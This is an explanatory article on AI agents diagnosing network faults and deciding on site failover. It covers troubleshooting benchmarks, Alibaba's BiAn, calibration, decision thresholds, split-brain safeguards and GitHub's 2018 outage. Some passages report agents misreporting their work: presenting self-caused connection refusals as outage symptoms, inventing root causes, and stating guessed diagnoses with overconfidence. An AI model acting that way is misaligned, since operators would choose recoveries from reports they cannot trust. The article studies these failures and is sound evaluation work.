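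An outdated network diagram can lead an agent to inspect the wrong device. If the company changed the path to the payment server last month and the diagram still shows the old one, an agent that trusts the diagram will inspect a router that the packets no longer cross, and find it healthy. Large operators regularly have this problem. Hamadanian and colleagues describe a cloud provider with more than 100 networking teams, which often change their own equipment without telling one another and whose troubleshooting guides are sometimes out of date. Tracing the live path, as in step 3, avoids the error but requires an extra query.

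Big networks also produce far more data than a model can usefully read. An incident at Alibaba Cloud generates 26.4 megabytes of alerts on average and sometimes more than a gigabyte (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks*). Models read text as word fragments called tokens, which are about four characters each, so the average incident comes to more than six million tokens. Other software has to select or summarise the alerts first, and it may leave out the line needed to find the cause.

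Agents can also produce misleading evidence themselves. In some Cloud-OpsBench runs, agents tested connections on the wrong port. The refusal they get is real, but an agent may then present it as a symptom of the outage.

An agent that stopped at step 3 would correctly report that the second router is dropping packets but miss the cause, which is the deleted route. Somebody might then restart the router, which wouldn't restore the route. Stopping early does more harm when there are simultaneous faults. If the deleted route and a failing cable both block payments, an agent that stops after restoring the route would declare the incident over while payments still fail. Cloud-OpsBench contains only single faults, so its results don't measure how agents handle simultaneous ones.

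### NIKA: faults in live emulated networks

*A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) measures how often agents successfully complete the loop. (This is a different team from Cloud-OpsBench's.) Its benchmark, NIKA, has 640 incidents based on 54 kinds of fault, including cut links, misconfigured routers, overloaded servers and attacks. For each incident, NIKA starts an emulated network, generates traffic, injects the fault and gives the agent more than 30 measuring and troubleshooting tools.

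The team tested three OpenAI models on 150 of the incidents. They ran each model twice and picked the faulty device at random each time.

| Model | Noticed a fault | Located it | Named the root cause | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 69% | 55% | 359 seconds |
| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 36% | 22% | 243 seconds |
| GPT-OSS:20B | 19% | 6% | 6% | 176 seconds |

GPT-5 noticed 89% of the faults and explained slightly more than half. The 89% calls for caution because every tested incident had a fault, so an agent that always reported one would have scored 100% for noticing. Six minutes is longer than the ticket company can spare.

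GPT-5 located 97% of link failures but only 58% of resource-contention faults, in which something is overloaded or corrupts part of its traffic without failing outright. Wang and colleagues read the logs of such runs and found that the agent tended to report only "link unstable" or "transient congestion", despite corrupted packets and overflowing queues in its own data. An operator can't choose a repair from "link unstable", because the link might need a new cable or less traffic, or it might be fine and the sending computer overloaded.

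The team built small, medium and large versions of four of the networks, averaging 11, 27 and 101 devices. Even the large versions had far fewer devices than a national operator's network. Agents noticed faults about equally well at every size, but as the networks grew, their scores for locating faults and identifying root causes fell, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini used nearly twice as many tokens.

The agents in FaulT-Bench averaged above 0.9 on real faults, but their networks had at most 32 devices and the scoring scheme was different. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models would probably do better on NIKA. I don't expect them to do equally well on every kind of fault, because the hard cases have faint symptoms that fit several causes, and that difficulty has little to do with how much the model knows about networks.

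### Right answers without evidence

The same injected fault can behave differently each time in a live network, so two agents may not face quite the same problem. ORCA-bench (Gong and colleagues, 2026) instead tests agents on recorded telemetry. It has 1,079 cases, and in 195 of them nothing is wrong. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for repairs, describes ORCA-bench as varying how specific the report is, when detection happens and whether several faults occur together. It also cites ORCA-bench's result that one model invented an implausible root cause in 40% of reports. That model was the weakest tested, so the figure can't be used as an estimate for agents in general.

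Cloud-OpsBench tests whether an agent had good grounds for its answer. Wang and colleagues injected 754 faults of 57 types into two demonstration applications on a four-machine cluster. OnlineBoutique is a shop made of 11 small programs, and TrainTicket is a booking system made of 41. After confirming that a fault had taken effect, the team recorded what 12 diagnostic tools returned. Agents choose their own queries, and the same query always returns the same recorded result.

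For every case, the team also wrote down which facts an investigator must establish. In one case, a currency converter is running but receives no requests, because the cluster sends requests only to programs labelled "env=production" and the converter lacks that label. The facts are:

- M1: no program is available to receive the requests
- M2: the cluster requires the label
- M3: the converter doesn't have it
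- M4: a configuration file shows both M2 and M3

The evidence is complete if the agent has established M1 and either M4 or both M2 and M3. An agent that finds only M1 and M2 may well guess the rest and name the right cause. Its partial score is (1 + ½) ÷ 2 = 0.75, but its evidence is incomplete because it never checked the converter's labels.

The table shows how often four of the eleven models named both the right component and the right type of fault, and how often they gathered complete evidence.

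| Model | OnlineBoutique: correct | OnlineBoutique: evidence complete | TrainTicket: correct | TrainTicket: evidence complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 78% | 65% | 53% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73% | 57% | 63% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 39% | 68% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42% | 55% | 25% | 39% |

An earlier version of the paper reported 76% correct answers and 38% complete evidence for the strongest model on OnlineBoutique, and Fu and colleagues still cite those figures. In the current version, the gap between the two scores is much smaller for most of the good models, though not for GPT-5. Such a large change suggests that the evidence score depends a good deal on what the annotators accept as proof. However, the team checked the current version by reading 100 runs with a correct answer but incomplete evidence. In 73 of them, the agent had stopped at a revealing error message without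 tracing it to its source. In another 22, it had guessed between causes it had not told apart. Only 5 runs contained a valid proof that the annotators had missed.

A benchmark counts a lucky guess as a correct answer, but such a guess can mislead an operator who has to choose a recovery. In one TrainTicket case, the login program could not reach its database. The agent saw refused connections, confirmed that nothing answered on port 34001 and concluded that the port number was wrong. This was correct, since the database listens on port 3306, but the agent never looked that up, and refused connections could equally mean that the database had crashed. A failover might be a sensible response to a crash, but it would not fix a wrong port number, because the standby runs the same software and probably has the same wrong setting.

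During an outage, an engineer can't look up the correct answer but can check whether the agent examined the port. The shares published by Wang and colleagues imply that this kind of check helps predict whether the agent is right. On OnlineBoutique, GPT-5 was right in about 90% of the cases where it had gathered complete evidence and in about 54% of the others. For Qwen3-14B the figures are roughly 61% and 20%, so the weaker model was often wrong even when it had all the facts. An operator could not expect to get exactly these percentages, because the annotators knew the true cause when they decided which facts were needed.

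Agents can investigate more thoroughly, but this takes more tokens. GLM-5.1, running in a plain loop with a limit of 50 queries, gathered complete evidence in 68% of OnlineBoutique cases and 38% of TrainTicket cases. The same model inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reached 83% and 81%. Codex used about 2.3 times as many tokens on OnlineBoutique and 1.6 times as many on TrainTicket. Accuracy rose less, from 81% to 86% on OnlineBoutique and from 55% to 67% on TrainTicket.

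Examples from past incidents helped less reliably. When the team gave three models records of successful investigations with similar symptoms, average accuracy rose from 70% to 79% on OnlineBoutique but fell from 58% to 56% on TrainTicket. Similar symptoms can have different causes, so a record of an incident with a different cause may lead the agent away from the check it needs.

TrainTicket's hardest cases resemble the gray failures that Azure's engineers described. The team overloaded a processor or delayed or dropped packets, while the programs could still appear healthy. GPT-5 solved 88% of the easy cases, 89% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Qwen3.5-Plus did best on the hard cases, solving 29%. The recordings probably made these cases harder than live faults, since an agent could not take new measurements, but GPT-5's score of zero is still a bad result for the kind of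 fault that most often escapes ordinary monitoring.

### Diagnosis in production networks

Alibaba Cloud has published one of the more detailed accounts of an AI system in real use, BiAn, which helps engineers find the faulty device when fixed rules don't repair an anomaly. In a typical week, the rules repair 2,377 anomalies in Alibaba's network and engineers handle the remaining 202. Alibaba had run BiAn for ten months when its developers described it in 2025.

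In BiAn, existing monitoring software first selects the most suspicious devices, usually about six. Language models summarise the alerts from 11 monitoring tools for each device, and others check each device for seven kinds of trouble, such as congestion or a connection that keeps dropping and returning. Another model then gives each device a score, with the scores adding up to 1. If no device stands out, BiAn drops the least suspicious ones and scores the rest again, this time also using the layout of the network and the order in which the anomalies began. The engineer gets a ranked list with explanations and makes the decision.

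NIKA's developers, Wang and colleagues, cite an accuracy of 95.5% for BiAn over 357 incidents at Alibaba. This isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 69% on NIKA because the tasks differ. BiAn chooses from a handful of devices that other software has already selected, so a random guess among six would be right 17% of the time. It is also scored on finding the faulty device, not on identifying what is wrong with it. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba report that BiAn improved accuracy by 9.2% over a baseline method. If that gain comes from the same test, the baseline was already right in 86% to 88% of incidents.

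The time savings are better evidence of BiAn's practical value. For ten months, Alibaba had additional engineers investigate incidents with BiAn and compared their times with those of engineers working without it. BiAn cut the average time to find the root cause by 20.5%, and by 55.2% for high-risk incidents. The same engineer can't investigate one incident twice, so Alibaba matched engineers of similar skill as best it could. Some of the difference may still come from who was on duty.

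Alibaba also replayed an older incident, in which its engineers had taken almost 19 minutes from the first alert to identify a faulty router. They first suspected a service update and spent time ruling it out. BiAn identified the router in 28 seconds. The replay may overstate BiAn's advantage, because the engineers had to wait for alerts to arrive, while BiAn received them ready for analysis.

BiAn's developers say that their seven kinds of trouble cover every incident "observable through alerts". A device that silently drops packets may raise no alert, and the developers put such faults outside BiAn's scope.

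To handle the volume of data, ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, uses *LogPilot*, a system that reconstructs the path of each customer request through the logs, groups similar paths and gives the model a few examples from each group. A diagnosis takes less than a minute and costs about seven cents. Its developers report that it located faults 54.79% more often than the best earlier methods. This is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 31% or from 60% to 93%.

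### Dependency graphs and causal inference

Older methods can do some of this work without a language model. If the ticket company keeps a map of which programs depend on which, software can search it for the one component whose failure would explain all the alerts. Suppose ordering, refunds and seat selection have all failed, all three use the database, and everything that doesn't use the database still works. The database is then the likely cause. Bilal and colleagues pointed out that such a search also takes little computation and is easy to inspect.

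Other methods infer the loss on each link from measurements of whole paths. When losses on different links are independent, the share of packets that gets through a path is the product of the shares that get through each of its links. If 90% of test packets arrive over links A and B, 90% over B and C, and all of them over A and C, then A and C lose no packets and B loses 10%.

*LinkSonar* estimates the losses on each link from test packets, without knowing the route each packet took. It is designed to handle several faults at once. In simulations, its F1 score stayed above 0.95 even with large numbers of failures. F1 combines missed faults and false reports, and a perfect score is 1. In six months at a data centre with hundreds of switches, it found more than 200 failures, including 13 silent ones, a type that BiAn excludes because they raise no alerts.

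*LinkSonar* can identify which link is losing packets but can't read the change log to find out why. A dependency map can only help find causes that it covers. In the Google incident, the map would have needed to include the traffic controller and its incorrect information about B4. Hamadanian and colleagues doubt that one statistical model could cover all the causal relationships in a large network, because the model would have to observe all the telemetry, and serious incidents are too rare to learn from.

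The methods work well together. BiAn already uses a rule from the older methods: if a device and those below it all have problems, the one above is the likely source. An agent could call a tool like *LinkSonar* to find the faulty link, then focus on working out what happened to it. For the silent faults on which agents score worst, I think this is more promising than giving the agent more logs to read.

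### Calibration

An operator who lets an agent start a failover needs to know how far to trust each diagnosis. A stated confidence is calibrated if it matches the agent's record, so that diagnoses given with 90% confidence turn out right nine times in ten. A common measure, the expected calibration error, sorts past diagnoses into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

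ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of diagnoses in group b and N is the total. Imagine an agent that makes 100 diagnoses. It states 90% confidence in 60 of them and gets 42 right, which is 70%. It states 60% confidence in the other 40 and gets 24 right, which is exactly 60%. The error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. That sounds small, but an operator who acted only on the 90% diagnoses would expect 6 wrong ones and get 18.

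An agent's confidence also has to be higher for right diagnoses than for wrong ones, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. If GPT-5 had answered "55% sure" to every incident in NIKA, it would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't have helped anyone decide which diagnoses to act on.

In 2023 Hamadanian and colleagues called measures of confidence and risk "non-negotiable" for fully automating this work. The main benchmarks still do not measure whether an agent's confidence matches its accuracy. Agents in Cloud-OpsBench submit a component and a type of fault without a probability, and NIKA scores accuracy, time and cost.

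BiAn uses the entropy of its scores, −Σ p log₂ p, as a kind of confidence measure. Entropy is high when the scores are spread out and low when one device dominates. Scores of 0.40, 0.28, 0.23 and 0.09 have an entropy of 1.84 bits, close to the maximum of 2 for four devices, while 0.84, 0.10 and 0.06 have 0.79. BiAn can skip its second stage when entropy is low, but low entropy only shows that the scores strongly favor one device, which may be the wrong one.

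BiAn's designers don't seem to trust the scores as probabilities. In their example, three runs on the same incident give one device 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 and a second 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. The second has the higher average, 0.47 against 0.43, because of a single odd run. BiAn therefore averages the rankings, and the first device wins because it ranked first in two of the three runs. This is a sensible way to choose a device, but it discards information about the model's confidence.

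The ticket company could check an agent's stated confidence against its own incidents, but it would need a lot of them. An agent that states 90% confidence but is right only 80% of the time still has about a one in five chance of getting at least 18 out of 20 diagnoses right, which would make the 90% look accurate. Even at four disasters a year, collecting 20 would take five years, and by then the company would have replaced the model and much of the network. It would have to inject faults to get enough cases, and an agent that is well calibrated on clean, single injected faults may still be overconfident when a real site fails.

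## Deciding whether to trigger recovery

Once the ticket company has an alarm and a diagnosis, it has to decide whether to move to the standby site. Neither is ever certain, so the company needs to decide in advance how sure it must be before it moves.

### The decision threshold

Let p be the probability that the disaster is real. If it is, failing over gains the company B compared with staying. If it is not, failing over costs C. The average gain from failing over is

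p × B − (1 − p) × C

and this is positive only when p > C ÷ (B + C).

If B is $200,000 and C is $600,000, the threshold is 600,000 ÷ 800,000, or 75%. If an order is worth $2 to the company, 200 orders a minute bring in $400, so B equals a little over eight hours of sales and C equals 25 hours.

That C is pessimistic. A needless failover that goes well would mean perhaps five minutes of lost orders and ten minutes of downtime, which would cost the company $6,000. A C of $600,000 assumes that every needless failover causes about a day of disruption, as one at GitHub did in 2018. If only one in ten went that badly, C would average about $65,000 and the threshold would fall to 25%. A company that rehearses its failovers, and so makes bad ones less likely, can therefore act on weaker evidence. In *Detection*, a page of its recovery guide, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, advises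 companies to review their recovery plan if managers decline to start recovery when they are about to miss their RTO, because those managers may lack confidence in the plan.

The company's alarm for a lost site is right about 7% of the time, far below the 75% needed to justify failing over. Failing over on these alarms would lose an average of $544,000 each time. A second signal multiplies the odds of a real disaster by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the signal is in a real disaster than in a false alarm. Raising the probability from 7% (odds of 7 to 93, or 0.075) to 75% (odds of 3) requires a likelihood ratio of about 3 ÷ 0.075 = 40. This calculation holds only if the signal's errors are independent of the alarm's.

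To meet that standard, a test purchase from another city that fails in 95% of real disasters may fail in no more than 2.4% of false alarms. The agents in FaulT-Bench would not have met it. Even if Claude Code and SADE had confirmed every real disaster, Claude Code's 11% error rate on healthy networks would give a ratio of about 9, and SADE's 24% would give about 4. Multiplying the two ratios would still give slightly less than the required 40. They also shouldn't be multiplied, because both agents ran on the same model and their errors may not be independent.

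### The value of waiting

Doctors have a similar problem when they must decide whether to treat a patient, order a test or do nothing. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that the patient has the disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test first between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one.

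The same reasoning works for a failover once it includes the cost of delay. Say the second signal appears in a share s of real disasters and a share f of false alarms, and waiting for it costs w if the disaster is real. (In a false alarm the service is running, so waiting costs nothing.) If the company waits and fails over only when the signal appears, its average gain is

p × s × (B − w) − (1 − p) × f × C

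Suppose s is 95%, f is 1% and the delay is five minutes, which makes w $2,000. Waiting for the signal is then better than doing nothing when p is above about 3%, and failing over immediately is better than waiting only when p is above 98%. When p is 7%, waiting gains about $7,600 per alarm on average. If the signal appears, the probability of a disaster rises from 7% to 88%, and the company should fail over.

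The range in which waiting is worthwhile narrows as each minute costs more. If those five minutes cost $100,000, the range is 6% to 85%.

Waiting also gives the fault time to end without a failover. When the company doesn't know how long an outage will last, a reasonable policy is to wait until the losses from waiting equal the cost of a failover. If the outage costs $400 a minute and a failover costs $6,000, that takes 15 minutes. If the service comes back sooner, the company was right to wait. Otherwise it pays $12,000 in total, which is the worst case and twice what it would have paid by failing over immediately. Mathematicians call this the ski-rental rule, after a skier who has to choose between renting and buying skis without knowing how often she will ski.

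Recovery targets often leave no time for such a wait because, as AWS points out, the RTO also has to cover detection, escalation and the decision itself. A 15-minute wait would use up the ticket company's whole RTO, so either the target is too strict or downtime costs the company much more than $400 a minute.

### Why a separate program should apply the threshold

An operator could write B and C into the agent's instructions and leave the comparison to the model. Tests with quiz and exam questions suggest that models do this badly.

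In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, that they would gain one point for a correct answer, lose λ points for a wrong one and score zero for declining to answer. Under these rules, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ ÷ (1 + λ). This is the failover threshold with B = 1 and C = λ, so a penalty of 3 again gives 75%. The models answered almost every question across penalties from 0.1 to 100, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

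On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini averaged −0.54 on a scale where declining every question scores 0. When the researchers applied the answering threshold to its stated confidence themselves, its score rose to −0.09. All ten models improved in this way, but all ten still scored below zero because their stated confidence was much too high. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89%, with a calibration error of about 0.5.

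Smaller models may hardly use the threshold stated in the prompt. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased the share further, but it fell by less than one percentage point. Moon also trained one model to follow thresholds. At a 75% threshold it answered 1% of questions, but it answered more than 93% when the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words. An engineer who made a similar edit to an agent's prompt to get shorter incident reports might remove its caution without noticing.

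Larger models do better, but still not well. Moon cites an earlier test in which four leading models declined more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had declined everything. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B also responded to the stated threshold but gave its own confidence too little weight, so one extra point of confidence offset a threshold increase of only about two-thirds of a point.

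None of these experiments involved an outage, and newer models may follow a threshold more faithfully. But comparing p with the threshold takes one line of ordinary code, so there is little reason to leave it to the model. Getting a trustworthy p is harder. When Moon adjusted the models' confidence using one set of trivia questions and applied a 75% threshold to another set, the result was again worse than declining every question. Calibrating an agent on injected faults carries a similar risk, because the calibration may not hold for real ones.

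### Split brain and how to prevent it

Failing over can be the right decision and still lead to split brain. At the ticket company, both databases could then sell the same seat, and no program could work out afterwards which passenger should keep it. Operators use four safeguards against this and related damage.

**Majority vote.** When two sites lose contact, neither can tell whether the other has failed or the link between them has broken. If each responds by taking over, both become primary. Engineers therefore add a third voter and let a site act as primary only while it holds two of the three votes. Each voter supports one site at a time, so the two sites can't both have a majority. This also holds with more voters, because any two majorities share at least one member. When the link between the sites breaks, the site that can still reach the third voter continues and the other has to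 stop. The third voter needs its own location, since one inside the primary data centre would fail along with it. For automatic failover of Oracle databases, AWS requires customers to put the observer program in a third availability zone, a separate group of data centres.

**Fencing.** The vote does not stop an old primary that was only frozen and missed the result. Fencing cuts it off so that it can't resume accepting orders when it unfreezes. The simplest way is to turn it off, and Commvault's *Failover and Failback Orchestration*, a manual for backup software, lists powering off the source machine as the first step of a planned failover. In an unplanned failover, the shutdown command may never reach the machine, so engineers can use a lease instead. A lease lets the primary accept orders for, say, 20 seconds at a time, and the primary must keep renewing it with a majority of the voters.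 If the primary can't renew the lease, it stops accepting orders, and the standby starts only after the lease has certainly expired.

A machine that freezes partway through an order might resume and finish it before checking its lease. To prevent this, each new primary also receives a higher number than the previous one, and the storage or payment system rejects any order with an old number.

Many faults end within seconds, so a short wait avoids some needless failovers. The length of the wait depends on how long the operator needs to judge the fault. Microsoft lets customers of its Azure SQL database service leave the decision to Microsoft staff, but the wait must then be at least one hour, because people have to check the scale of the outage and reduce it. An answer in *Azure SQL Database Failover Group* (2021), a thread on Microsoft's support forum, adds that staff use the hour to try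 to repair the primary, since a forced failover could lose up to five seconds of data.

An intermittent fault can make a service switch back and forth between the primary and the standby, which engineers call flapping. Each switch can cause data loss and downtime. Humio's *DR Failover*, the manual for a log-storage product, describes a lock on the primary's health check that keeps traffic from returning automatically after a failover. The ticket company could similarly allow one automatic failover and require an engineer to re-enable the mechanism before the next.

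A language model should not replace the vote, the fencing or the switching limit, and it should not be able to shorten the minimum wait. If the link between two sites broke, a copy of the agent at each site would read different telemetry, and each could reasonably conclude that the other site was dead. A better model would not solve this, because it still couldn't get the information it needs across the broken link. The majority vote works even when nobody knows whether the site or the link has failed. Speed is also a problem, because leases expire in seconds, whereas agents in the repair tests by Fu and colleagues took 68 steps on average, within a limit of one hour. An agent is more useful before the vote, for judging questions such as whether a change made an hour earlier explains the alarm. It could also request a longer wait.

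### The GitHub outage of October 2018

GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes an incident in which the majority vote on whether to trigger recovery worked, but service was still degraded for a day. No language model was involved.

At 22:52 UTC on 21 October, technicians replacing faulty optical equipment broke the connection between GitHub's network hub on the US East Coast and its primary data centre there. The connection came back 43 seconds later, but by then Orchestrator, the program that managed GitHub's databases, had already begun making West Coast databases the primaries. Its copies on the West Coast and in a public cloud on the East Coast could still reach each other, so they had the majority needed to do this.

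When the connection returned, GitHub's applications sent their changes to the West Coast. The East Coast databases held several seconds of changes that had never been copied there, including 954 changes in one of the busiest groups of databases. Each coast now had data that the other lacked, so GitHub could not simply switch back. Staying on the West Coast was also difficult because the applications still ran on the East Coast, and sending most of their database requests across the country was too slow for them.

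Alerts began at 22:54, and by 23:02 engineers had found that the databases were in an unexpected arrangement. While they worked out how to restore the old one, nearly 40 minutes of new changes accumulated on the West Coast. The team decided to keep all of them, although many users would be unable to use the site. It also paused some services to protect data, then spent hours restoring several terabytes from remote backups.

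The primaries were back on the East Coast at 11:12 the next morning, but many of the copies that answered users' requests were hours behind, and growing daytime traffic slowed them further. They caught up by 16:24. GitHub then worked through more than five million delayed notifications to other companies' systems, dropping about 200,000 that had passed an internal time limit. It declared the incident over at 23:03, after 24 hours and 11 minutes, roughly 2,000 times as long as the original fault. GitHub reported that it had lost no user data, though it was still reconciling a few seconds of changes by hand.

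GitHub said Orchestrator had "behaved as configured". The configuration was at fault because it let Orchestrator promote databases across the country, which the applications could not handle. GitHub had not discovered this problem earlier because it had never had an internal network break of that size. It then changed the configuration to stop Orchestrator from promoting databases across regions, and planned to start testing failure scenarios deliberately.

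In terms of the decision rule, GitHub had set C too low. Two years earlier, GitHub (2016) said it expected to detect and recover from the failure of a primary database within 30 seconds. It called a failover without a failure "wasteful", while failing to act when necessary meant an outage. That comparison was fair for a move between neighbouring machines, but in this case a needless failover across the country caused the outage. A minimum wait of one minute before cross-country moves would have prevented it, but would add one more minute of downtime in a real loss of the East Coast site.

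An agent probably would not have prevented the outage. It would have had less than a minute to act, and probably no document it could read described how the applications would behave with a database 4,000 kilometres away. It might have found the problem in a rehearsal if someone had asked it to check this for each application.

### Right diagnosis, wrong action

The decision rule simplifies by treating failover as the correct response to every real disaster. At the ticket company, for instance, a failover might not fix a corrupted table. The p in the rule should therefore be the probability that the proposed action will help, which is lower than the probability that the diagnosis is correct. The R2Act benchmark measures how much lower it can be.

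Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, injected faults into six of the programs that make up Online Boutique, the demonstration shop that Cloud-OpsBench also used. They kept 302 incidents covering eight types of fault. For each one, a method receives logs, system events, measurements and the state of the machines. It must name the faulty program and the type of fault, then choose a recovery plan. A plan consists of one of seven operations, a target and any further details that the operation requires:

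- restart a program
- run more copies of it
- return it to an earlier version
- raise its memory limit
- undo a configuration change
- repair name resolution or a connection to another program
- do nothing

The researchers listed valid and invalid plans for each incident, based on the fault they had injected and the state the system should return to. A plan counts as valid if it is on the valid list and permitted in that incident. In one incident, a fault in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses, stopped the shopping-cart program from looking up other programs' addresses. Repairing name resolution for the cart was a valid plan, but restarting the shop's front page was invalid because it would leave the DNS fault in place.

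The best results came from five models in the Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax, DeepSeek and GLM families, each with a retrieval system that looked up relevant material. They named the right program in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents but produced a valid plan in only 36.8% to 60.3%. Even when a model identified both the program and the type of fault correctly, 39.5% to 62.0% of its plans were invalid, compared with 59.1% to 75.3% without retrieval.

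About two-thirds of the invalid plans used the wrong operation. Most of the others used a plausible operation but were incomplete or malformed. Doing nothing accounted for only 1.1% of the invalid plans.

The DNS faults, which make up 96 of the 302 incidents, lower these rates considerably because all five models failed on every one. Without those incidents, the best model's plans were valid about 88% of the time and Qwen's about 71%. Qwen's DNS plans often left out which connection to repair, and a form that rejects incomplete plans could catch this. But the published error counts imply that about half or more of the five models' DNS plans had the wrong operation, which a form could not fix.

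Qi and colleagues also tried a fixed table that assigns one operation to each type of fault. Given the true diagnosis, the table produced a valid plan 59.9% of the time. The best language model produced one 60.5% of the time on the incidents it had diagnosed correctly. Once the cause was known, the models did barely better than the table on this test.

To check the labels, the team injected all 302 faults again and carried out Qwen's plans on a running system. All 146 valid plans restored service within 75 seconds, which is good evidence that they work. The test is weaker evidence that the other plans don't work, because the researchers counted a recovery only if the plan was already on the valid list. A plan that fixed the shop in an unlisted way would have counted as a failure.

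R2Act doesn't include failover between sites or any healthy system where doing nothing would be correct, so its percentages don't carry over directly to disaster recovery. They do show that comparing diagnostic accuracy with the 75% threshold would be misleading. Qwen's diagnosis was completely right in 94.7% of incidents, but its plans were valid in only 48.3%. None of the five models produced valid plans in at least 75% of incidents.

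For smaller actions, a success rate of 48% can be good enough. If a needless restart does a tenth as much harm as a useful one does good, the success rate only has to exceed 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9%. Each action therefore needs its own threshold, and the operator must decide separately which actions also need a person's approval.

### Failover, partial shift, waiting or a phone call

A full failover is only one of the company's choices.

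| Choice | Possible gain | Possible cost | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full failover | Restores service after the loss of a site | Recent orders, or a day of disruption if the move was a mistake | A site that is almost certainly lost, and a rehearsed move |
| Partial traffic shift | Helps some customers and tests the standby | Conflicting orders if both sites accept changes | A primary site that works badly but still works |
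| Waiting | Time for a second signal or a repair | Lost sales for as long as a real fault lasts | Brief or doubtful faults |
| Calling a person | Knowledge that is not in the telemetry | The same lost sales, plus the time to reach someone | Expensive mistakes and affordable minutes |

The standby's size affects the choice between the first two. AWS's *Disaster recovery options in the cloud* describes a "warm standby" as a complete but smaller copy of the service, which can serve some customers immediately but must grow before it can serve all of them. A cheaper arrangement keeps only the databases running and must start the application servers before it can serve anyone. Sending every customer to a small standby could overload it, but AWS's routing tools let an operator send a chosen percentage.

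Moving 10% of its customers to the standby also helps the ticket company locate the fault. If purchases work at the standby but fail at the primary, this suggests a fault at the primary site. If they fail at both, the likely cause is something the sites share, such as the 08:45 software release, and a full failover would not help.

Selling tickets at both sites is risky, though, because it deliberately creates split brain. AWS describes three ways to handle changes when two sites are active. All changes can go to one site, which is safe but useless if that site's database has failed. Each customer or route can be assigned to one site, which avoids conflicts but takes preparation. Or both sites can accept all changes and keep the latest when two conflict, which for train tickets would mean taking a seat away from the first buyer. The ticket company has prepared none of these, so it could safely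 shift only customers who are just looking at timetables.

The usual advice for short faults is to wait. Under Microsoft's *Disaster recovery guidance*, recovery is warranted only when an application has lost its database connection for a prolonged period, and customers decide how long an interruption they can tolerate. Microsoft's *Failover groups overview & best practices* recommends that customers keep the failover decision themselves. Microsoft explains elsewhere that its staff often don't trigger a failover, because they concentrate on ending the outage first. For operators who automate the decision, AWS's *Automating your DR strategy* suggests building in manual overrides, and AWS's *REL13-BP05 Automate recovery* recommends a way to abort a recovery already under way. At the ticket company, an abort is easy until the standby accepts its first order, after which the company has a smaller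 version of GitHub's problem.

The ticket company can afford to call the engineer before failing over. Her twenty minutes of diagnosis and five minutes on the phone cost $10,000 in lost sales, a twentieth of B. If her judgement is as reliable as the second signal described earlier, the company should fail over without her only when it is already about 97% sure. A phone company losing emergency calls can't wait 25 minutes and needs an automatic response, preferably one with a small C, such as diverting only the affected calls.

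The company also has to decide in advance what happens if the person on call doesn't answer at night. The agent could collect a second signal while it waits. If the test purchase from another city also fails, p is 88% and the agent can start the failover without that person, provided that someone has tested how the applications will behave at the recovery site.

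## Carrying out the recovery and checking that it worked

A failover is a sequence of changes, and a mistake in an early step may only show up in a later one. At the ticket company, a script carries out most of the steps, but the agent starts each one, reads the result and decides whether to continue. It can misjudge any of these results.

### A site failover, step by step

1. The agent checks the standby's data and capacity. The copying software may report that the 09:00 copy succeeded even if it copied an empty file. A better test is to look up the newest order in the standby's database and compare its number with the latest confirmation email. A gap of 800 orders matches the expected four minutes, but a gap of 12,000 would mean that copying stopped an hour ago. The site may also be too small, since it normally serves nobody. If one application server handles 25 orders a minute, the standby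 needs eight, plus some spare for customers who all come back at once. Only a rehearsal with simulated customers can confirm the 25.

2. It stops changes at the primary. Blocking orders on the website leaves other routes open, such as ticket machines in stations or a nightly refund program. The agent should attempt a harmless change through every route and confirm that the primary refuses it.

3. It promotes the standby's database, so that this database now accepts changes. Promotion commands often return before the work is finished. An agent that takes "accepted" to mean "done" may send customers to a database that still refuses orders, or it may assume the command failed and run it again. Writing a marked test record to the standby and reading it back shows whether the promotion has finished.

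4. It redirects traffic. Customers' devices remember a website's address for a while, often several minutes, so some people keep arriving at the old site. An agent that looks up the address from inside the data centre may get the new one at once and conclude that everyone has moved. Lookups from several outside networks, and a count of visitors at each site, would show who is still missing.

5. It tests the service as a customer would. A test from inside the company may bypass the bank altogether, so the agent has to buy a real ticket from an outside connection, then refund it. It should do this for each kind of purchase that matters, because at Optus ordinary calls worked while emergency calls failed.

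6. It watches the service. One successful purchase doesn't show that the site will cope with the evening rush. The agent should compare the order rate with the usual 200 a minute and keep comparing for long enough to catch a slow relapse.

7. Days later, it fails back. The worst mistake here is to copy in the wrong direction and overwrite the new orders with the old database. At 200 orders a minute, that would destroy up to 288,000 orders for each day spent at the standby. Before any copying starts, the agent should confirm which site holds the newest order.

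### Three benchmarks on running systems

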